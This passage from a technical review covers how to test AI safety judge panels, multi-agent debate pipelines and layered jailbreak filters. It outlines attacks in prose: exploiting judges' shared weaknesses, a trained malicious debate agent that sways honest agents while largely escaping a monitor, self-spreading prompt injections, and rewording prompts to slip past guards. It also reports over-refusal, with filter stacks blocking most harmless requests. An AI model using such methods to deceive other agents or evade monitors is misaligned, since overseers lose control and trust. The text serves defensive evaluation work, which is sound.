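| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The shared weakness makes almost no difference with three judges, so a test of a small panel would not reveal it, but with 21 judges it accounts for nearly all the successful attacks. Neither adding judges nor requiring every judge to approve brings the success rate below 10%. The errors in this example have a correlation of only 0.26, lower than in Kohli's panel or the one at Amazon. The 10% figure also holds only if the attacker hits the weakness by luck. An attacker who knows the weakness can use it in every attack, and the success rate then approaches 100%.

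A shared weakness can also be too rare to raise the measured correlation much. Suppose seven judges each err on 10% of ordinary texts, almost independently, but all fail on one kind of text that makes up a thousandth of the traffic. The correlation is about 0.009, and the effective number of judges is 6.6 out of 7. An attacker who finds that kind of text still beats the panel every time, so a low correlation on ordinary texts does not prove that judges will fail independently under attack.

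Even without an attacker, correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often the whole panel fails. Suppose three judges each err half the time. In panel A, either none of them errs on a text or exactly two do. In panel B, either exactly one errs or all three do. If each panel's possible combinations are equally likely, the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated in both panels, and the effective number of judges is 3 in both. But all three judges err together on a quarter of texts in panel B and never in panel A.

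*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and reports a measured difference of this kind. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested got the same 5.2% of questions wrong. Two standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 questions, so the true value could be from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above both predictions.

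For judges that give scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an attacker gains by searching. The attacker produces $K$ candidate texts and submits the one with the highest average score. If each judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the panel overrates that text on average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

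With 1,000 candidates, this is $3.7\sigma$ for one judge and $1.2\sigma$ for nine independent judges. For nine judges with Kohli's correlation, it is $2.5\sigma$, and adding more such judges without limit would lower it only to $2.3\sigma$. The formula assumes that the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search. An attacker who learns from each result and moves towards the judges' shared mistakes can break that assumption.

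Checking whether the judges disagree doesn't help, since they can all overrate a text by the same amount.

### Measuring it on a real system

A developer of a safety filter should calculate the correlation between judges' errors separately for harmful and harmless texts. Pooling the texts can create a correlation even when the judges share no weaknesses. Suppose two judges each miss 40% of harmful texts, independently, and make no mistakes on harmless ones. If half the texts are harmful, the pooled correlation is 0.25, although it is zero on harmful texts alone.

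Measuring how far judges fail together requires correlations between their errors, not just their verdicts, and errors can be identified only with human labels under a single policy. The seven safety judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, which means their overall agreement was only modestly better than chance. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found positive but moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on jailbreak attempts. This limited agreement may not reflect different errors, because judges that apply different definitions of harm will disagree even if each applies its own perfectly.

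When a panel is under attack, the share of harmful texts that fool enough judges to pass is a more useful measure than the effective number. If an attack fools every judge on every text, the judges' verdicts don't vary, so the correlation between them can't be calculated and the effective number is undefined.

A developer can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. In the study's worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify 11%. The check can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it would miss an attack that makes every judge consistently call a harmful text harmless.

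### What makes judges fail differently

Using different model families helps a little on average. The correlation fell from 0.53 within families to 0.34 across them in the Amazon panel, but only from about 0.44 to 0.39 in Kohli's. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Models from different companies may also have a connection that isn't public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

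A lower correlation may also do little to reduce shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models using two kinds of probe that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, in the formula for two judges, shared acceptances also depend on each judge's error rate. If each accepts 25% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their shared acceptances from 13.0% to 11.1%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each judge's error rate to 20% lowers them to 9.8%.

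Two smaller studies found no benefit from mixing model families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. *Viva La Vida* (2026) offers possible evidence of a benefit. In its system for finding mathematical proofs, a Gemini verifier approved three unsound proofs out of twelve opportunities, and a GPT verifier rejected all three. But the GPT verifier never approved anything, so its rejections may show strictness more than independence.

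Choosing judges by how they behave works better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps replaced strong judges that duplicated one another with weaker ones. This improved both diversity and accuracy, and in the panels chosen mainly for diversity, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Their method requires labelled texts. The method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) requires only the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions. It measures how much better two models' answers compress together than their length and mix of characters would predict, and treats models whose answers compress well together as similar. Panels of five dissimilar models gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for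 equally accurate panels chosen at random. Neither study involved an attacker.

Training judges on different data could plausibly make their failures more independent, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause without testing it. The best experimental evidence is the distillation study by Angell and colleagues, in which training one model on another's answers made the two more vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The study shows that shared training can create shared weaknesses, but not how far separate training data would reduce them.

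Giving the judges different prompts improves accuracy less than using different models. In the Amazon panel, three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, and one family with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of commercial A/B tests and found that panels mixing two models or two prompts did about as well as unmixed ones.

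Giving judges different evidence is more promising in principle, because a disguise that fools a judge reading the request may be absent from the reply. None of these panel studies tested this directly. Layered safeguards read different inputs, so the closest available test is how strongly their failures correlate under attack.

Checks that don't use a language model have the strongest theoretical case. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting an error common to all the judges requires an outside reference or further assumptions, and they recommend combining sources that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. Running a program or checking a proof by computer can supply an outside reference, but no comparable test exists for whether a text is harmful.

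Human reviewers are the obvious alternative to AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But this probably overstates how independent a real panel of reviewers would be, because the estimate draws each label at random from the 100 available for that item, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

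## Testing agents that review or debate each other

The judges on a panel don't read each other's verdicts, so one judge's mistake can't cause another's. In a multi-agent pipeline, models read what other models wrote. A later agent can correct an earlier agent's mistake or adopt it, and a single text from an attacker can reach every agent through the messages they share.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) gives an example of debate correcting errors. Two teams of agents turned written problems into mathematical optimisation models. On 34 problems, both teams' first answers were wrong, so a judge choosing between them would have failed every time. After debating, the teams got 8 of these right.

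Whether communication helps overall depends on how often it repairs a verdict and how often it spoils one. Let $e$ be the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong before it reads the other agents' messages. Let $c$ be the share of those wrong verdicts that it then corrects, and $s$ the share of right verdicts that it then abandons. Its error rate afterwards is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

If an agent is wrong 30% of the time, corrects half of its mistakes ($c = 0.5$) and abandons 10% of its right verdicts ($s = 0.1$), its error rate falls to 22%. If an attacker's arguments raise $s$ to 0.4, the error rate becomes 43%, which is worse than the agent's 30% alone. Right verdicts usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a modest rise in $s$ can cancel the benefit of a large $c$.

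### Who reads what

| Design | What an agent reads | Where one agent's wrong message goes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind parallel review | The text | Nowhere, although its vote still counts |
| Sequential review | The text and earlier agents' findings | To every later agent |
| Debate | The text and the other agents' arguments, over several rounds | To every agent, and any of them can answer it |
| Coordinator with summaries | The coordinator reads only summaries from the other agents | To the final decision, if the summary repeats it |

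An instruction hidden in the text reaches every agent in the first three designs. A coordinator that reads only summaries has some protection, because the summaries may leave out the attacker's exact words. But it can't notice anything else they leave out, so an agent that writes a misleading summary may decide the outcome.

### How much the extra agents add

The best-known evidence for review by several agents is *AutoDefense*, which tested the pipeline of two analysing agents and a judge described earlier. The paper disguised 390 harmful questions with a fixed combination of two known jailbreak techniques and collected five GPT-3.5 replies to each. The attack succeeded on 55.74% of these replies with no defence, and on 7.95% with three agents running on LLaMA-2-13B.

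A single agent running on the same model, told to follow the same steps, cut the attack success rate to 9.44%, so the two extra agents account for only about 1.5 points of the 48-point reduction. They also lowered the share of harmless replies that the system refused from 9.2% to 6.8%, but raised the average time per reply from 2.81 to 6.95 seconds. With Llama Guard, a trained guard model, the attack success rate was 21.3%.

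The developers repeated the comparison with nine models running the agents. Five of them show the range of results.

| Model running the agents | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False refusals, one agent | False refusals, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.4% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.9% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 37.3% |
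| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

Going from one agent to three improved one of the two rates and worsened the other for seven of the nine models. A developer could get a similar trade-off by adjusting the threshold of a single judge. Only LLaMA-2-13B, the model used for the headline result, and Vicuna-33B improved on both rates.

Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent helped LLaMA-2-7B more clearly. False refusals fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, but the attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. The four-agent system gave about the same protection as the single agent, with fewer than half the false refusals. Llama Guard was trained differently from the other agents' model, which may have mattered more than the extra conversation.

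Models and attacks have changed quickly since then, as *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* points out. AutoDefense did worse when two later studies retested it. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, ran it against four newer jailbreak methods, and up to 18.3% of attacks succeeded. In *GuardrailAgent*, AutoDefense caught 47.3% of jailbreaks that had already drawn an unsafe reply from the answering model. Both retests were run by researchers promoting rival defences, who had little reason to tune AutoDefense carefully.

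### Defences that learn from earlier attacks

Hu and Hooi add a memory to the pipeline. One agent identifies the type of disguise a request uses and looks up at most two stored rules about it. A second agent decides whether to answer or refuse, and a third writes the reply. A fourth checks the reply and, if it was harmful, writes a new rule about that disguise. All four agents use the same model.

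The tests of the four-agent defence used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with 520 harmful requests and four existing jailbreak methods. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 5.1% to 58.0% of requests, depending on the method and the model. With the four agents, they succeeded on 0.1% to 3.5%. The single-model baseline was an instruction to refuse harmful requests. It sometimes had no effect; for example, one method succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 57.0% of the time with or without the instruction.

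The memory may not be the main reason for the memory-based system's low attack success rates. AegisLLM, a multi-agent defence that keeps no memory between requests, held the same four attack methods to success rates of 1% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.4% to 3.5% for the memory-based system.

The test also favoured a system with a memory, because it sent all the requests for each jailbreak method in a row, and the first few successes produced a rule that stopped the rest. On Gemini, the success rate was near zero after the first 20 requests. An attacker who switched to a new method after each success would gain much less from the earlier ones, but would also run into fewer rules. The agent that identifies disguises is another weak point. If it labels a request benign, the system neither applies a rule nor learns from the result, even if the reply is harmful.

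The defence made 3.07 times as many model calls as an undefended model and took 1.43 times as long. Hu and Hooi's figures show more false refusals as the memory grows, although they write that there is no increase. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to look dangerous, the system refused 3.6% with an empty memory and 9.6% after it had learned from all four methods. They attribute the rise to the agent that labels requests, not to the memory itself, but either way the system refuses more harmless requests.

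*GuardrailAgent* also learns, but mostly from published material. Its input agent compares a request with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. Its output agent compares the reply with about 900 stored replies to successful jailbreaks. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests. They protected three older answering models from nine known jailbreak methods and a collection of jailbreaks people used in practice.

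With ChatGLM3-6B as the answering model, the system detected 93.9% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.0% for the guard model Llama Guard 4. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. These requests were mostly ordinary, such as asking for help with an email, which made them a much easier test than XSTest. A request cost about $0.006 if the input agent stopped it and $0.009 if it went through both agents. The two agents took 6.8 and 3.6 seconds, respectively.

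The input agent alone detected 93.1%, so adding the output agent raised detection by less than one percentage point, to 93.9%. A harder test used only the jailbreaks that made ChatGLM3-6B produce unsafe output. The input agent missed 13.7% of these, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of the ones it missed. The results strongly support using a large store of known attacks but only weakly support adding a second agent. The store contained prompts made with some of the tested methods, including PAIR and GCG, so the 93.9% is little evidence of how well the agents would detect unpublished methods.

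### A critic and a defender

Debate is best supported as a way to grade responses. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 target model versions. The prompts came from 100 harmful goals, either unaltered or disguised by one of 11 jailbreak methods.

The system first screens out obvious refusals, picks five safety questions relevant to the case and removes meaningless text from the response. A critic then argues that the response is harmful and a defender argues that it is not, for up to three rounds. A judge reads the exchange and gives a score out of ten. With Qwen3-14B in every role, the system's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.733. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.759, but the debate cost only 46% as much as using GPT-4o. An earlier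 multi-agent judge, JailJudge, reached 0.555 on the same Qwen model.

The comparison without debate is more informative, because the model stays the same.

| Rounds of debate | Agreement with people (kappa) | Cost per response, in hundredths of a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 4.66 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The differences between two, three, four and five rounds are small, and all these runs used the same benchmark, so three rounds may not be best on others. The system also beat JailJudge on JailJudge's own dataset, 0.684 to 0.601, so its lead is not limited to HAJailBench.

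This is a much larger effect than *AutoDefense* found from adding agents. But Lin and colleagues did not test three independent runs of the version without debate, which would have cost 3.72 hundredths of a cent, slightly less than one three-round debate. Kappa also combines missed harm and false alarms in one number, so someone who wants to use the debate as a filter can't get a false refusal rate from this result. They would also need to test the screening step separately, because a response mistaken for a refusal never reaches the critic.

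### Who the attacks were aimed at

| System | Attack | What the attack was adjusted to |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoDefense* | A fixed combination of two known techniques | Chosen because it worked well on the answering model |
| Critic and defender | 11 jailbreak methods, plus unaltered requests | The answering models, for some methods |
| Self-evolving defence | Four existing jailbreak methods | None of the defending agents |
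| *GuardrailAgent*, main test | Nine known methods and a public collection | The answering model, for some methods |
| *GuardrailAgent*, injection test | Five standard prompt injections | Fixed texts meant to make the input agent unsure |
| *GuardrailAgent*, synonym test | Repeated synonym substitution | The similarity score from the store of known prompts |

None of these attacks was optimised against all the agents together. The results support using such pipelines against people who reuse known jailbreaks, but they don't show whether the pipelines would stop someone who can query the complete system and keep improving the attack. Hu and Hooi say their defence is robust to an adaptive attack that combines several disguises, but their results tables cover only the four existing methods.

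The last two tests of *GuardrailAgent* come closest to an adaptive attack. Adding standard injections to the jailbreaks lowered the input agent's detection rate from 93.1% to as low as 85.9%. The agent did not appear to obey the injected instructions, so the researchers attributed the drop to the added text making the jailbreaks look less like the stored examples.

In the other test, another model replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the store. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the store, 48 of those got past the whole input agent, and 20 produced a successful jailbreak. That is a success rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the original prompts. The attack stopped rewording a prompt as soon as it got past the store, even if the new wording no longer worked on the answering model or was easier for another check to catch. An attacker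 who scored each candidate by its effect on the complete system would have kept the original wording where it worked better.

### One compromised agent in a debate

Much stronger attacks on debate exist, although the clearest measurements come from question answering rather than safety judging. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent into a debate with three honest ones. All four answered multiple-choice questions, read one another's arguments and revised their answers over three rounds. The malicious agent argued for a particular wrong answer. It had access to the honest agents' instructions but not their weights.

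Ju and colleagues ran the honest agents on Qwen3.5-9B and the malicious agent on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They trained the malicious agent against a simulation of the group built from about 3,000 recorded debates, then refined it with about 3,000 live debates. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

This result excludes the malicious agent's own vote, so all the damage came from honest agents changing their answers. If the honest agents had answered without reading other agents' messages, the malicious agent could not have influenced them.

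Training accounted for most of the attack's effect. Without training or the simulation that helped it choose arguments, the same small model lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. A tester who only instructed a model to mislead the group would therefore have found a loss of 8 points, when a determined attacker could cause a loss of more than 43. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy to 42.8%. A separate AI monitor that read the transcripts identified the trained agent in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for that earlier attack.

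Ju and colleagues tried three defences that limit or filter which messages an agent takes into account. Accuracy under attack rose to between 32.3% and 46.1%, still far below 68.9%. Training the honest agents worked much better. They learned from attacked debates to prefer the answer they would have given without the attack. Their accuracy was then 68.8% under attack and 71.3% without one, so the training had not stopped them from benefiting from debate. The defence also held against the best earlier attack. However, nobody retrained the malicious agent against the new defence, so the 68.8% applies only to an attack that does not adapt.

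The malicious agent's position also matters. In a second experiment, the agents tried to agree on a number while the malicious agent tried to stop them. It did the most damage when it could message every honest agent and less when it could message two. When it could message only one, at the end of a chain or through a stubborn central agent, it had no effect. The attack's effectiveness also depended on the model. It was the strongest of the attacks tested on four of six other models, but it had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

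An outside attacker starts with no agent in the group. One way to influence the debate is to tailor the request to the debaters, and *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines jailbreaks structured for this purpose. Another is to take over one of the agents with a prompt injection.

### Instructions that spread

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that an injected instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. It spread even when the agents did not share all their messages, so limiting what they share is not a sufficient defence. Their proposed defence, LLM Tagging, greatly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 injection routes in a six-agent system. Four changes to the system's architecture together cut the injection success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

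In large groups, the spread resembles an epidemic. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, studied 128 agents that chat in random pairs and keep a small album of images. In each pair, one agent shows the other an image, which the other then saves. The attacker plants an altered image that triggers harmful behaviour and that agents tend to pick out and show again. If $p_t$ is the share of agents infected at round $t$, then on average

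$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\, p_t(1-p_t) - \gamma\, p_t$$

Here $\beta$ measures how easily the infection passes to a healthy agent, and $\gamma$ is the chance that an infected agent recovers by itself. A small infection grows whenever $\beta$ is more than twice $\gamma$. In the worst case, when $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0, an infection that starts with 4 of the 128 agents reaches 51% of them after 8 rounds and 95% after 13. The main experiments without a defence, where the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B, came close to this worst case. The infection reached 47% to 55% of agents after 8 rounds and passed 95% between rounds 13 and 15. It spread slightly less on three other models, reaching 41% to 45% after 8 rounds and peaking at 91% to 92%.

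The attack makes infected agents repetitive, and the defence uses this to detect them. Before each real conversation, an agent simulates several conversations in which it plays different characters. A healthy agent varies its images and what it says, while an infected one keeps returning to the same image. If the simulated conversations are too alike, the agent searches its album for the cause and deletes it. With this defence, the attack never reached more than 5.47% of the agents. Under an earlier defence, which spreads a harmless competing image through the group, the attack reached over 94% of them at some point in most tests.

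The check wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of healthy agents and roughly doubled the running time. In a separate test, the clean-up removed 97.7% of the malicious images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. The attacks altered the image to different degrees, but they did not try to keep the agents' behaviour varied, as an attacker who knew about the check would.

A pipeline of three reviewers is too small for a jailbreak to spread gradually from agent to agent, and most such pipelines don't keep images between conversations. The danger is more direct, because a single message carrying the jailbreak may reach every agent by the next step.

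### A test plan

A tester can find out whether communication makes a system safer by running the same models on the same labelled texts, harmful and harmless, under five conditions.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents judge blind, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts | The best single agent | The value of several judges |
| The same agents read one another's messages | The blind agents | The effect of communication |
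| One model uses the same total compute | The communicating agents | Whether separate agents are worth having |
| One communicating agent is compromised, at each position in turn | The communicating agents without an attack | The damage possible from each position |
| One blind agent is compromised | The compromised agent that communicates | How much of the damage comes from persuasion |

For the second condition, each agent should record a verdict before and after reading the others. This gives the correction rate $c$ and the abandonment rate $s$ directly, and both should be calculated separately for harmful and harmless texts. Only changed verdicts count as evidence. If communication corrects 30 of 300 verdicts and makes 15 others wrong, the net gain of 15 is a little over twice its standard error of $\sqrt{30+15}$, or about 6.7. If it corrects 20 and makes 15 wrong, the gain could easily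 be chance.

The single model in the third condition can use its compute for longer reasoning or for several independent runs, and both are worth trying. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. Debates among seven agents from three model families generated 4.5 to 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but brought little benefit, even on ordinary questions with no attacker present. Accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.6% on one set of questions, hardly changed on another, and fell on the other two, from 77.0% to 75.4% and from 83.4% to 80.2%.

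The tester should try at least three levels of skill for the compromised agent: an agent that always returns the wrong verdict, one with instructions to persuade the others, and one trained on transcripts of the group. The gap between 61.0% and 25.4% in the experiment by Ju and colleagues shows that stopping at the second level would be misleading. In a pipeline like *AutoDefense*, the compromised agent could be either of the two analysts, the coordinator or the judge. A compromised judge controls the outcome by definition, so the results for the other three are more informative.

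The risk at each position is the damage a compromised agent could do there multiplied by the chance of an attacker compromising it. An agent that reads the attacker's raw text is easier to compromise than one that reads only another agent's summary. To estimate the chance of compromise, testers can plant injections in the text and check every message the agents send. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a pipeline can produce a safe final response even when its intermediate steps are unsafe. If the pipeline keeps a memory, an injected instruction that fails on one request may still be stored during later ones, so the test should continue for several requests after the injection.

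## Testing layered filters and guard models

An attack on layered safeguards has to get past every layer. Developers often justify extra layers by multiplying their miss rates, so that two filters that each miss one harmful request in five should together miss only one in twenty-five. This is true only if the harmful requests that get past one filter are no more likely than others to get past the second.

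### Two layers facing the same input

As with two judges, if two layers fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their failures have a correlation of $r$, both fail on the same input with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each of two layers fails 20% of the time and the correlation between their failures, $r$, is 0, both fail 4% of the time. If $r$ is 0.6, both fail $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16$, or 13.6% of the time. That is still better than the 20% failure rate of one layer alone, but the second layer now stops only 32% of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 80% when $r$ is 0.

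The formula applies only to layers that receive the same text, so it can fail when one layer rewrites the request before the next receives it. As with judges, $r$ depends on the texts used to measure it.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a tester who wants to know whether two safeguards fail together could measure any of three things.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What the result shows |
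|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past both |
| Joint failure | Sends the same prompt to both safeguards | How often both fail on one input, which is what the formula describes |
| Success against the assembled system | Attacks the complete system | What an attacker achieves in practice |

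Suppose separate attacks beat a likelihood filter and a guard model on the same 70 of 100 requests. Their shared vulnerability is then at its maximum. But the guard might catch every prompt that beat the filter, and the filter every prompt that beat the guard, so joint failure on those prompts would be zero. Someone attacking the complete system would look for new prompts that get past both, and might find them for 50 of the requests or for none. That number can't be determined from shared vulnerability or from joint failure on the earlier prompts.

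### Seven safeguards, alone and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on the seven-part stack described earlier. They used two chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One attack was a genetic search that tried about 720 prompts per request. In the other, an AI model tried about 24 prompts per request, rewriting them based on the chatbot's replies. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced, and each attack ran three times with different random seeds.

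The table shows the results of the genetic search on Vicuna. A harmless request counts as a false refusal if a safeguard blocks it or the chatbot refuses to answer.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 8% |
| Simpler text statistic | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 39% |
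| Vote over garbled copies | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3.0% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

Five of the seven safeguards had no detectable effect on this attack, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection. With the guard model alone, 9 of 300 attempts succeeded. Adding the other six safeguards reduced this to 7 of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while false refusals rose from 26% to 83%.

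The guard was nearly useless against the model that rewrote its own prompts. That attack was weaker overall, succeeding on 22% of requests with no safeguard, but it still succeeded on 19% with the guard. The search against the guard may have had an advantage, since the study began searches against safeguards from prompts found without one. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search only added framing around the harmful request, which the guard still recognised, while the attacking model reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. The 2.3% for the full stack comes from the genetic search, so it may be far too low for an attacker that rewords requests.

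How well other safeguards worked also depended heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that contained a known adversarial string but none of the prompts from the genetic search. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts that the genetic search had tailored to it.

### Repeated attacks fail together too

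Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared vulnerability by recording which of the 100 requests each attack succeeded on, then correlating the records for every pair of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the fifteen pairs without the guard model. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But the researchers also ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard. On average, the successes in two runs had a correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is smaller than the gap of up to 0.094 between the three estimates behind the average. Two safeguards therefore failed on the same requests about as much as undefended Vicuna did from one run to the next.

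The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests mainly because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard lowered the average correlation between failures from 0.585 to 0.171. Without the undefended runs, a tester would have wrongly attributed the pattern to the safeguards' designs, when it comes mostly from the requests. The lower correlation doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, however. The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, but only because it stopped almost everything and left few failures to compare.

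An automated grader classified which attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers then relabelled 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader to classify, without seeing its verdicts. With the researcher's labels, the undefended correlation was 0.594, and no pair without the guard had a higher correlation.

### The same prompt through every layer

To test whether the safeguards failed together, the researchers collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended chatbot, and sent all 800 through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever Vicuna wrote, not because they shared a blind spot. Two other safeguards also passed on Vicuna's output for at least 770 of the 800 prompts.

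A tester can catch this by running the same prompts without any safeguard. If a layer's failures match those of the undefended chatbot, the layer adds nothing. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended chatbot, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A high block rate is therefore poor evidence of protection unless the tester knows whether the blocked prompts would have succeeded.

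### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each layer separately might forecast the whole stack's failure rate by counting the requests on which every separate attack succeeded. For the six safeguards without the guard, this forecast was 47.3%, but the assembled stack let through 57.3%. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so combining them lowered the rate by about 7 points instead of the forecast 17. The researchers also assembled four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone, although the forecasts were 7 to 9 points lower than the measured rates.

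Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Luck in the search is a simpler explanation for the pairs. With an undefended success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula predicts that two runs both succeed on about 67% of requests. Counting overlaps would forecast a 7-point improvement even if both layers did nothing. The forecast for the larger stack is probably too low for the same reason, since any of its six separate searches could fail by bad luck. Under either explanation, combining the results of separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

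### Why harmless requests suffer more than expected

The assembled stack refused 83% of harmless requests instead of the predicted 60%. Luck can't explain the difference, because nobody searches for better wordings of harmless requests, and the 83% was identical in all three runs. On 23 of the 100 requests, the stack refused even though no safeguard caused a refusal on its own. The system prompt and the vote over garbled copies both change what the chatbot generates, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone.

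On a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen because chatbots tend to refuse them wrongly, the stack refused 398 (99.5%). The undefended chatbot refused 16%.

Even with each threshold set to block 1% of general instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Developers need to set thresholds on text that resembles their own traffic and then measure false refusals on the complete system.

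Correlation between safeguards is useful on harmless requests because their false refusals overlap. The seven safeguards refused 60% of the harmless requests between them, but would have refused 81% if their refusals had been independent. A good second layer therefore misses different attacks from the first but wrongly refuses the same harmless requests. Choosing a layer that differs on both may improve security but make the product much more annoying to use.

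### How far results from old chatbots carry over

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat both date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The researchers needed a chatbot that an attack could often beat, because results on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, varied too much to compare pairs. Without a safeguard, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

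The full stack on Llama-2 let through none of 300 attacks but refused every harmless request in both test sets. Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for the best of them alone. The results on this second chatbot therefore also give reason to be wary of untested stacks, although the percentages are weak evidence of how a current product would perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider measuring shared failures among safeguards that rarely fail an open problem.

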